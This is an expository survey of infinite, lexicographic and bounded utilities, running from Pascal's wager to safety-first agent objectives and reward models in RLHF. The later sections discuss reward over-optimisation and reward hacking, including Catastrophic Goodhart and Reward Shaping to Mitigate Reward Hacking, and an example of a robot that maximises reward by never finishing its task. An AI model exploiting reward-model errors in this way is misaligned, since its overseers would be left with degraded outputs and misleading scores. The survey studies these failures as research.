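We saw that if Heaven has a utility of +∞, a tiny chance of it is worth as much as a certainty. Hájek pointed out that Pascal's calculation therefore gives no reason to prefer belief. Suppose that God exists with probability p, and that if he does, believers go to Heaven. Believing has an expected utility of p · ∞ = ∞. But so does tossing a coin and believing only if it lands heads, because ½p · ∞ is also ∞. Even deciding not to believe has infinite expected utility, because someone who does so may still come to believe later.

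Lexicographic utilities avoid this problem. Let Heaven be worth (1, 0) and an ordinary life (0, b), where b measures worldly happiness. The first entry of the expected utility is p for believing outright and p/2 for the coin toss, so believing is better. Hyperreal utilities, which Herzberg uses, give the same result, because if Heaven is worth an infinite number H, then pH is greater than ½pH.

This makes the argument valid, but it also makes any action that raises the chance of Heaven by a trillionth better than any amount of worldly happiness. If two religions promise the same Heaven to their own followers alone, the agent should join the more probable one, however small the difference.

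### Ignoring infinitesimal differences

Hájek also discussed the requirement that no finite benefit should make salvation better. Hyperreals don't satisfy this on their own, because H + 1 is greater than H. Lehmann's *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* instead counts a positive x as larger than a positive y only if (x − y)/x is positive and not infinitesimal. Under this rule, H + 1 and H count as equal, so the requirement is met. H is still larger than H/2, so a smaller chance of salvation is still worse than a larger one.

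However, the rule violates Independence. In one of Lehmann's examples, a lottery offers a holiday in Hawaii with probability p and nothing otherwise. A second lottery is the same, except that the losers get a magazine. If the magazine's utility is infinitesimal compared with the holiday's, the rule ranks the two lotteries equally, even though a magazine is better than nothing. Lehmann argues that someone who thinks only about the main prize need not be irrational.

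Under a lexicographic objective, the magazine would still break the tie. The difference matters, for example, when a patient thinks a long life is infinitely better than anything else and two hospitals offer the same chance of successful surgery. If only one hospital pays compensation when surgery fails, a lexicographic patient prefers that hospital, but a patient who follows Lehmann's rule is indifferent.

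Lehmann claims that his approach can also produce a version of maximin, which judges an option by its worst outcome, but the utilities in his example favour the option with the best possible outcome. He gives the worst of three outcomes a utility of ε², the middle one ε and the best 1, where ε is a positive infinitesimal. An even chance of the best and the worst is then worth about ½, far more than the middle outcome's ε. Utilities of −1, −ε and −ε² would give a maximin rule, but his axioms cover only positive utilities.

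Infinite utilities don't have to be unbounded in the sense that causes the St Petersburg paradox. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that utilities should be bounded because otherwise a tiny chance of some prize would justify giving up a long and happy life. Lehmann replies that this argument doesn't apply if a long and happy life is infinitely good and nothing is better. His reply is consistent with Russell and Isaacs's theorem, which allows one outcome to be infinitely better than another but rules out values that keep doubling.

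### Lists or hyperreals?

Molnar (2017), in *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*, changes Savage's axioms to allow for people who wouldn't bet their lives against a penny at any ordinary odds. Such a person violates Savage's axiom P6. If we split the possible states into finitely many events, at least one event has a probability that isn't infinitesimal, and the person would rather get nothing than accept a gamble that gives death in that event and a penny otherwise. Molnar's version of P6 allows countably many events, so each can have an infinitesimal probability.

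Molnar derives hyperreal expected utility by applying the transfer principle to Savage's theorem. But this gives a result about internal preferences and hyperfinite partitions, while the new axiom concerns ordinary preferences and countable partitions. In the short proof, Molnar doesn't explain how to get from the first to the second, so the proof doesn't establish the theorem as stated.

Lists and hyperreals are equivalent in simple cases. When a and b are real, the list (a, b) contains the same information as the number aH + b and gives the same order. Similarly, Halpern (2018) proves in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* that if there are finitely many states, every nonstandard probability measure ranks real-valued bets in the same way as some list of ordinary probability measures. With infinitely many states, nonstandard probabilities can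 represent more preferences than lists.

Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, connect the two approaches more generally. They assume that a person's preferences are complete and coherent, where coherence means roughly that no finite combination of exchanges she accepts leaves her with a loss. If her gambles include all constant payments and can be added and rescaled, a utility function whose values are power series in an infinitesimal represents her preferences. The gambles may be unbounded, so the theorem also covers St Petersburg tickets. The value of a sum of gambles is the sum of their values, so tickets with identical odds, such as X₁, X₂ and Z above, can't all have the same value.

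### Do real-valued rewards limit intelligence?

Samuel Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, probably won't lead to artificial general intelligence if the rewards are real numbers. The argument is roughly this:

1. Suppose some songs are significantly more beautiful than others. A real-valued score measures this accurately if there is a fixed gap r, greater than zero, such that one song is significantly better than another exactly when its score is higher by at least r.
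2. There might be songs x₀, x₁, x₂, …, each significantly better than the one before, and a song y significantly better than all of them. No real-valued score is then accurate, because scores that keep rising by at least r eventually pass any number, including the score of y.
3. Real-valued rewards would therefore mislead an agent that composes songs.
4. A generally intelligent agent could at least attempt such a task.
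5. So training with real-valued rewards probably won't produce one.

Alexander offers a mathematical example for readers who doubt that beauty has this structure. Each theory in an infinite sequence proves that the theory before it is consistent, and a further theory proves that all of them together are consistent.

Step 2 is correct, but it depends on the fixed gap. Rewards of 0, ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on for the songs, and 1 for y, put them all in the right order, which is enough for an agent that only has to choose the best available song. The shrinking gaps matter if the agent takes chances or can't measure rewards precisely. But if songs have a maximum length and use a fixed set of piano keys, there are only finitely many of them, and the gaps don't have to shrink.

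Alexander's argument about general intelligence is weaker, because the rewards used in training don't limit the numbers an agent can reason about. Mathematicians reason about infinite numbers with finite strings of symbols, and an agent could learn to do the same from a reward of 1 for each correct proof. The argument requires that rewards reproduce the structure of every task an agent can understand, which the theorem doesn't show.

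Alexander also considers the reply that large finite rewards are good enough. Suppose an agent can press a red button, which always gives a reward of 1, or a blue button, which gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing otherwise. If we replace the infinite reward with 1,000,000, the agent should eventually switch to red. After the 1,048,576th blue press, the next reward takes another 1,048,576 presses, and the red button would give more than 1,000,000 over that many presses. We could raise the blue reward as the waits get longer, but Alexander replies that this works only in environments simple enough for the designer to work out the right behaviour in advance. However, the example needs an agent with no limit on its lifetime, because if the agent can make at most N presses, any fixed blue reward above N is enough.

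A better argument against real-valued rewards doesn't need infinite sequences. Alexander quotes a complaint from research on cancer treatment that designers have to pick an arbitrary finite penalty for a patient's death, although they want the agent to avoid it no matter what else it has to give up. That preference violates Continuity even when there are only three outcomes.

Laurent series, which we met in connection with Blackwell optimality, are enough for the medical case, but Alexander proves that they have too few levels for some other tasks. Alexander considers the surreal numbers more promising, though hardly practical. Hyperreals have enough levels, but Alexander doubts that they will ever be useful as rewards because they depend on a free ultrafilter. An agent needs only pairs of real numbers to put one goal above another, and these require no ultrafilter.

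### Rewards with strict priorities

Shakerinava and colleagues apply Hausner's theorem to agents that act step by step. Outcomes are finite sequences of events. They add an axiom called Memorylessness, which requires that for every event e, either putting e in front of any two lotteries leaves their order unchanged, or putting e in front makes all lotteries equally good. In the second case e is terminal, and nothing that happens after it matters.

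The utility of a sequence that starts with e and continues with τ is then

u(e·τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ)

where r(e) is a list of rewards and Γ(e) is a matrix that replaces the usual discount factor. If e isn't terminal, the lotteries that follow it have the same order as before, so their old and new utilities represent the same preferences. Lexicographic utilities are unique up to multiplying by a matrix of a certain form and adding a fixed list, and these are Γ(e) and r(e). With two goals, the formula becomes

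u₁(e·τ) = r₁ + g₁₁u₁(τ)

u₂(e·τ) = r₂ + g₂₁u₁(τ) + g₂₂u₂(τ)

with g₁₁ and g₂₂ positive. The more important utility can affect the less important one, but not the reverse. If e is terminal, the matrix is zero.

Without a further assumption, finitely many entries are not always enough, although Shakerinava and colleagues state that they are. Even a single possible event e gives infinitely many sequences: e, ee, eee and so on. Suppose an agent compares two lotteries with finitely many prizes by finding the longest run of e's to which they give different probabilities, and prefers the lottery that makes this run more likely. This ranking satisfies all the axioms, including Memorylessness, because putting e in front lengthens every run by one. But each run is infinitely better than all shorter ones, so the ranking needs infinitely many entries.

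We can rule out such cases with an axiom that limits the number of levels, like Fishburn's, which Blume and colleagues mention. Alternatively, we can use the more general lists that *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) takes from Hausner and James Wendel's 1952 work. These lists need not have a most important entry, but for any two different lists, there must be a most important entry among those where they differ.

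The problem doesn't affect their main example, which needs only two levels. They assume that some outcome, the disaster, satisfies an axiom called Safety First, under which any lottery with a positive chance of the disaster is worse than every lottery without one. They keep Continuity for lotteries that can't lead to the disaster. Every safe outcome then has utility (0, u′), where u′ is an ordinary real-valued utility, and the disaster has utility (−1, 0). *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* proves a similar theorem for preferences that satisfy Continuity only within a certain set of lotteries, and derives it directly from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

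If an event e is neither terminal nor a disaster, Safety First and Memorylessness give

u(e·τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))r(e) + γ(e)u₂(τ))

where r(e) and γ(e) are now ordinary numbers. If τ ends in disaster, then u₁(τ) = −1 and u₂(τ) = 0, so the whole sequence is worth (−1, 0), however much reward the agent collected first. A disaster after a thousand good years is therefore exactly as bad as one today. If every policy carries at least some fixed risk at each step, disaster is certain in the long run. With bounded, discounted rewards, all policies then tie in the limit, even if one of them can be expected to last a thousand times longer than another.

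### How a tiny risk overrides everything else

Safety First compares a risky lottery with a safe one, but it also determines how to compare two risky ones. Suppose lottery X has a 1% risk of disaster and otherwise yields 1 unit, while lottery Y has a 1.0001% risk and otherwise yields a million units.

1. Both plans give at least a 1% chance of disaster. By Independence, we can remove this shared part and compare what remains.
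2. In the remaining 99%, X pays 1 for certain. Y still has about a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and otherwise pays a million.
3. By Safety First, the remainder of X is better, so X is better than Y.

X also has the higher utility, at (−0.01, 0.99) compared with about (−0.010001, 989,999) for Y. The second entries don't matter because the first ones differ, and X's first entry is higher. X would still be better if we replaced the million with any other number or made the difference in risk a billion times smaller.

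An agent that estimates risks precisely will rarely find two plans with exactly the same risk, so its second goal will rarely affect what it does. Errors in the estimates can also determine its choice. Suppose it estimates the risks of two plans as 1.00003% and 1.00001%, and each estimate may be wrong by a tenth of a percentage point. It has almost no evidence that the second plan is safer, but it will choose that plan however much more reward the first offers. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only where goals can't be traded off, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

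### Thresholds, slack and large penalties

Several other rules give safety priority without letting every small difference in risk decide. They can be compared on three plans:

- A: a 1% risk of disaster and an expected reward of 1
- B: a 1.5% risk and an expected reward of 2
- C: a 2% risk and an expected reward of 2.5

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Lexicographic | A |
| Risk of at most 1.8% | B with probability 40%, C with probability 60% |
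| Slack of 0.6 percentage points above the lowest risk | B |
| Penalty of 150 for a disaster | B |
| Penalty of 300 for a disaster | A |

The 1.8% threshold is an example of a constrained decision process, in which the agent maximises expected reward subject to a limit on expected risk. This rule violates Independence. B is better than C because C breaks the limit. Independence requires B to stay better when each option is mixed with a 40% chance of B, which leaves B unchanged and turns C into the mixture in the table. But that mixture is better than B, because its risk is exactly 1.8% and its expected reward is 2.3.

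The best policy can also depend on where the agent starts. If the agent faces this choice only half the time, and no risk otherwise, it can always choose C and keep its overall risk at 1%, but it can't do so if it always faces the choice.

Shakerinava and colleagues prove that lexicographic rewards avoid both problems. Every finite decision process has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, never randomises, and depends only on the current state. Their proof assumes that all the diagonal entries of Γ are below 1. Safety First doesn't meet this assumption, because a disaster counts the same whenever it happens, which makes the first diagonal entry equal to 1.

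A short argument fills this gap when the discount factor for ordinary reward is below 1. Let v(s) be the lowest risk of disaster that any policy can achieve from state s. If the agent always picks actions that keep the expected value of v unchanged, its chance of disaster by any given time is at most v(s). Its total risk is then as low as possible, and it can maximise reward among these actions in the usual way.

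Slack means treating risks as equal if they are close enough. Comparing the plans in pairs this way leads to a cycle. With a slack of 0.6 percentage points, B beats A and C beats B, because each has a higher reward and a similar risk. But A beats C, because A's risk is a full percentage point lower. We can avoid the cycle by measuring slack from the safest available plan, as in the table, but then the choice depends on plans that the agent doesn't choose. If A becomes unavailable, B is the safest plan left, C's risk is within the slack, and the agent switches from B to C.

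A finite penalty satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, since it only subtracts a fixed amount for a disaster. It also sets exactly how much risk the agent will accept for a given reward. For finitely many plans, a penalty gives the same ranking as the lexicographic rule if it exceeds the largest difference in reward divided by the smallest positive difference in risk. As with discount factors close to 1, no single penalty works for every problem. For plans X and Y, the penalty has to be about a trillion. At that size, ordinary computer arithmetic loses differences in reward much below 0.0001, so storing risk and reward as two separate numbers may be more practical.

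Lexicographic objectives work best when many plans tie exactly on the most important goal. For example, if an agent has many ways to reach a destination with certainty, its second goal can be to get there as quickly as possible.

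## Do these problems arise for utility functions learned from data?

Someone who writes an agent's objective by hand can decide that safety comes first. Developers of language models usually fit a utility function to people's choices instead, because nobody has a formula for a good answer. Many of the earlier theorems don't apply directly to such functions. A language model that can read and write only a limited amount of text has finitely many possible answers, so one of them has the highest utility. A finite set of answers can't contain the infinitely many prizes of a St Petersburg gamble or Basu and Mitra's uncountably many streams. The theorems matter again if someone extends the fitted function to an unlimited range of outcomes, and the data don't determine which extension is right. Rare extreme values and the distant future can cause problems even in finite systems.

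### How comparisons become numbers

A reward model gives each answer to a prompt a real-valued score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual way to train one. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer looks for scores that make these choices as probable as possible. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that A beats B depends on the gap between their utilities:

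P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d = u(A) − u(B)

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. Adding the same number to every utility does not change these percentages.

Suppose A wins 99 of 100 comparisons. The best-fitting gap d makes the predicted probability equal to the observed share, so 1/(1 + e^(−d)) = 0.99. This gives e^d = 99, so d = ln 99 ≈ 4.6.

If A wins all 100 comparisons, the probability of the data is (1/(1 + e^(−d)))^100, where d is the utility gap. This rises towards 1 as d grows but never reaches it, so no finite gap fits best. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) describes the same problem for a player who has never lost, and gives a general condition from 1957 for avoiding it. However we split the options into two groups, each group must contain an option that has beaten some option in the other. If annotators always prefer harmless answers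 to dangerous ones, the gap between the two groups has no finite estimate. Butler's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives a procedure for analysing data when some estimates don't exist. Much of the theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that no option is almost certain to win, but *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) drops this assumption.

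An infinite estimate is not evidence of infinite value. People would also choose two dollars over one dollar every time, although the difference in value is finite. If the true gap is 7, A wins 100 comparisons in a row about 91% of the time. A perfect record is evidence against small gaps, since a gap below about 3.5 would produce one less than 5% of the time, but it sets no upper limit on the gap.

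In practice, developers get finite scores by limiting the scores, stopping the training early or penalising large values. Suppose we choose the gap that maximises the logarithm of the data's probability minus λd²/2. The result depends on λ as follows:

| Penalty λ | Fitted gap, 99 wins of 100 | Fitted gap, 100 wins of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.14 | 3.36 |
| 0.01 | 4.55 | 7.23 |
| 0.0001 | 4.59 | 11.38 |
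| 0 | 4.60 | no finite value |

A weak penalty hardly changes the reward gap between two answers when one wins 99 of 100 comparisons, but it determines how large the gap can get when one wins all 100. Theorists sometimes simply assume that rewards are bounded. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves an error bound for learned rewards, assuming they lie between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, no answer can then beat another more than about 73% of the time, so such a model can't represent a 99% win rate.

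### Why finite data can't settle the framework

We also can't establish from a finite record of choices that one goal has infinite priority over another. We saw that for finitely many plans, a large enough penalty for disaster gives the same ranking as a lexicographic rule. The following proof, which is not taken from a published source, extends this to any two goals. Suppose an agent has a lexicographic utility (u₁, u₂), and we have seen it choose Aᵢ over Bᵢ for i = 1, …, n. The options may be lotteries with finite expected values of u₁ and u₂.

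1. Let aᵢ be Aᵢ's lead over Bᵢ in u₁, and bᵢ its lead in u₂. Since the agent chose Aᵢ, either aᵢ is positive, or aᵢ is zero and bᵢ is positive.
2. Now use the real-valued utility u₁ + εu₂ for some positive ε. Aᵢ's lead is then aᵢ + εbᵢ.
3. This is positive for every ε unless aᵢ is positive and bᵢ negative. In that case it is positive as long as ε is below aᵢ/|bᵢ|.
4. There are finitely many of these limits, so the smallest is above zero. Any positive ε below it reproduces all n choices.

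For example, let u₁ be minus the risk of disaster and u₂ the expected reward. Suppose that whenever two risks in our record differ, they differ by at least 0.001, and that the rewards never differ by more than 100. Then any ε below 0.00001 fits the record. If we pick 0.000005, a disaster counts as a loss of 200,000 units of reward. Now suppose the agent can gain one more unit of reward by taking an extra one-in-a-million risk of disaster. It would refuse under the lexicographic utility but accept under the real-valued one.

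If an agent whose choices contain no random errors accepts a higher risk of disaster for a higher reward even once, avoiding disaster can't have infinite priority for it. No finite number of refusals can prove that the priority is infinite. When choices do contain random errors, even repeatedly accepting the risk shows only that the priority is probably not infinite.

Similar reasoning applies to bounded utility. If every option in the record has finitely many prizes, one of these prizes has the highest utility. The recorded comparisons stay the same whether the utility function is capped at that level or grows without limit for better prizes outside the record. Any case for a bound must therefore come from something other than the data, such as the arguments about infinite lotteries.

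Dale (2022), in *The Model Theory of Falsification*, proves a related result about rankings without lotteries. A complete and transitive ranking has a real-valued utility function only if it satisfies Separability, which requires a countable set of options, called markers here, such that whenever y is better than x, at least one marker lies between them or ties with one of them. Dale shows that adding Separability to a theory of preference whose axioms are about individual options, rather than sets of options, doesn't rule out any further finite observations. This is because any finite pattern the original theory allows can also occur with only countably many options, and those options can serve as the markers.

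Dale's theorem supports the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who argued that Separability has no empirical content and is assumed only for mathematical convenience. This is a good defence of using real-valued utilities to describe past choices. It is weaker when an agent uses them to make new choices, because utility functions that agree on every recorded choice can rank new options differently.

More data helps only within the assumed framework. According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), exact choice probabilities determine the total reward of each sequence of states up to an added constant, and therefore determine the best policy. This result assumes a Bradley–Terry formula, which already represents each total by a real number. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) finds that several reward functions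 often fit equally well even with infinite data.

Language models can produce near-lexicographic choice data. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated how much models would pay for features. When Gemini-3.1-Pro played a student told to make the most budget-friendly choice, price alone predicted every choice. In that case, the method failed to give stable trade-offs between price and other features. The model may have given price absolute priority or a very large weight. In the same work, Llama 3.2 3B always chose whichever option came first, so a perfect pattern need not reflect a preference about the options.

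### Rare errors with very high scores

After fitting a reward model, developers train the language model to produce answers that score well. Training too hard on the scores can result in nonsensical text, a failure that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls over-optimisation. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the original model. It is proportional to the KL divergence

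D(P‖Q) = sum of P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over all answers x

where Q gives the original model's probabilities and P the new model's.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this safeguard can fail. They write an answer's score as its true utility plus an error. If the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, there are policies with an average score as high as we like and a KL divergence as small as we like.

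For example, suppose the original model's scores exceed t with probability 1/t², for every t from 1 upwards. Its average score is 2. If we raise the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a million to 1%, keeping the relative frequencies the same above and below that level, the average rises to about 22, and the KL divergence from the original model is only 0.08. If we instead raise the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000, the average is again about 22, but the divergence is only 0.00015. If these high scores are errors, the new model can be almost exactly as useful as the old one despite its much higher average.

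When scores are light-tailed, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited rise in the average score. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true utility and error are independent and light-tailed, and utility is unbounded, then weakening the KL penalty raises expected true utility without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models that were small even in 2024, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Pythia's scores for 30,000 random sequences looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat did too, though its scores for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results are reassuring about the two models, but other researchers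 had found over-optimisation in small reward models too. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in those models depend on true utility, whereas their favourable theorem assumes they do not.

They point out that a model with a limited context has finitely many inputs, so its scores are bounded and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But a bound helps only if it is low enough. In the example with scores above 1,000, capping every score at a million would leave the new average at about 22.

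*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises results on selecting more strongly for a high score. Selection remains useful if true utility has a heavier tail than the error, but it becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail becomes heavier in comparison. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalises making very rare answers much more common. If the tails are sub-Weibull, any fixed limit on this divergence bounds the average score. Sub-Weibull tails include some heavy tails, such as e^(−√t), but not the 1/t² tail in the example.

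### Tests of bounded rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested bounded rewards directly in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Their method, Preference as Reward, replaces an answer's score r with 1/(1 + e^(−(r − r₀))), where r₀ is the score of a reference answer from the original model. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new answer beats the reference, so it lies between 0 and 1. By default, they average this probability over ten reference answers.

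They trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on about 33,000 examples, using a reward model that agreed with about 70% of the test comparisons. DeepSeek-V3 then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. The table shows win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, corrected for answer length.

| Reward used in training | Limits | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
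| Unchanged score | none | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | above and below | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a Bradley–Terry probability | above only | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | above and below | 67.0% |
| Preference as Reward | above and below | 70.8% |

Clipping the score did no better than leaving it unchanged, perhaps because the clipping limits move with the average score. A bound alone is therefore not enough. Fu and colleagues conclude that a reward should also rise quickly at first and then level off gradually.

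In further tests, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama3.1-8B's also collapsed when trained on unchanged scores, while Preference as Reward kept both stable. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily with either reward. Preference as Reward had little effect on the best win rate reached during training, and its main benefit was keeping performance high for longer. All the tests used dialogue data and models of at most 9 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about frontier models.

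The experiments also don't show that heavy tails caused the failures. Fu and colleagues mainly blame unstable training, because the critic, the part of the system that predicts future reward, has trouble learning from very large rewards. In line with this, the benefit was smaller for a training method without a critic.

As with bounded utilities for happy lives, bounding a reward also changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose the reference answer scores 0, and compare a policy that always scores 4 with one that scores 10 or 0 with equal probability. The risky policy has the higher average score (5), but under Preference as Reward it is worth about 0.75 and the safe policy about 0.98. Favoring the safe policy may be desirable when high scores are probably errors. But Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If we clip the agent's rewards,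 it has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

Another approach is to correct the scores where data is scarce. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar answers. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, while those trained with the pessimistic model did better without one. This suggests that poor extrapolation is a large part of the problem, whether or not the scores are bounded.

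### Utilities fitted to language models' own choices

Researchers also fit utilities to the choices that language models make themselves. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They presented each pair in both orders and used a Thurstonian model, which gives every outcome a normally distributed utility. The probability of choosing x over y is

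Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where μ is the mean utility, σ² its variance and Φ the standard normal distribution function. Larger models fitted this formula better. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, and the utility of a lottery came closer to the expected utility of its prizes.

Later studies have confirmed part of this picture. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four domains. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, although the paper also reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. Such high accuracy supports a consistent ranking of the tested outcomes, but by the ε argument, it doesn't show that a real-valued utility is correct for untested ones.

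The sizes of the utilities are less reliable than their order. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models in two experiments, one of which measured utilities for 50 outcomes. It asked for the choices either directly or as part of a task, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad order of outcomes across categories stayed the same, but exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

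Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested language models' estimates of what a person would pay. If someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, for example, she should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. They found that the estimates were not self-consistent and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them. Relying on a fitted utility's extreme values is therefore risky, since even its ordinary trade-offs depend on the question asked.

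Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates also depend on a choice of formula. They describe the utility of N units of a good as a·ln(N) + b, which is unbounded for positive a, and report that this often fits very well. But the function 1000 · (1 − N^(−0.001)) never exceeds 1,000 and differs from ln(N) by less than 0.4% for every N from 2 to 1,000. No realistic experiment in that range could distinguish the two. A gamble that saves e^(2ⁿ) lives with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, has infinite expected utility under the logarithm and at most 1,000 under the other function.

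No published experiment appears to fit lexicographic or hyperreal utilities to a language model's choices, or to test whether its utilities are bounded. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) comes closest, by asking models how much they would pay to play the St Petersburg game. It also varies the maximum payout, the number of plays, and the player's wealth and occupation. Such tests can show whether a model's bids change sensibly with the game. But a low bid alone could reflect bounded utility, a logarithmic utility of money, doubt that the bank could pay, or a tendency to ignore small probabilities.

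### Discounting beyond the data

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts after 1 to 60 months. Hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward n months away by 1/(1 + kn) for some positive k, fitted GPT-4o's choices closely. Exponential discounting, which multiplies the reward by γⁿ, fitted them poorly.

One unit a month forever has a finite total value under exponential discounting but an infinite one under hyperbolic discounting, where the total is the divergent sum 1/(1 + k) + 1/(1 + 2k) + 1/(1 + 3k) + …. Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models place considerable weight on future value. The data supports this for five years at most, since a curve that is hyperbolic up to month 60 and exponential afterwards fits every choice equally well. Choices about money may also reflect interest rates rather than how a model discounts utility.

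*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that if people compare single steps by their rewards, the discount factor has no effect on their choices, so nobody can infer it from those choices. It also shows that reward functions that differ by a constant can predict the same choices but have different optimal policies when the length of a task varies. Suppose a robot loses one unit of reward per step until it finishes a task. Adding 2 to every step's reward doesn't affect comparisons between equally long episodes, but the robot now gains one unit per step, so it does best by never finishing. Without discounting, the value of never finishing changes from −∞ to +∞.
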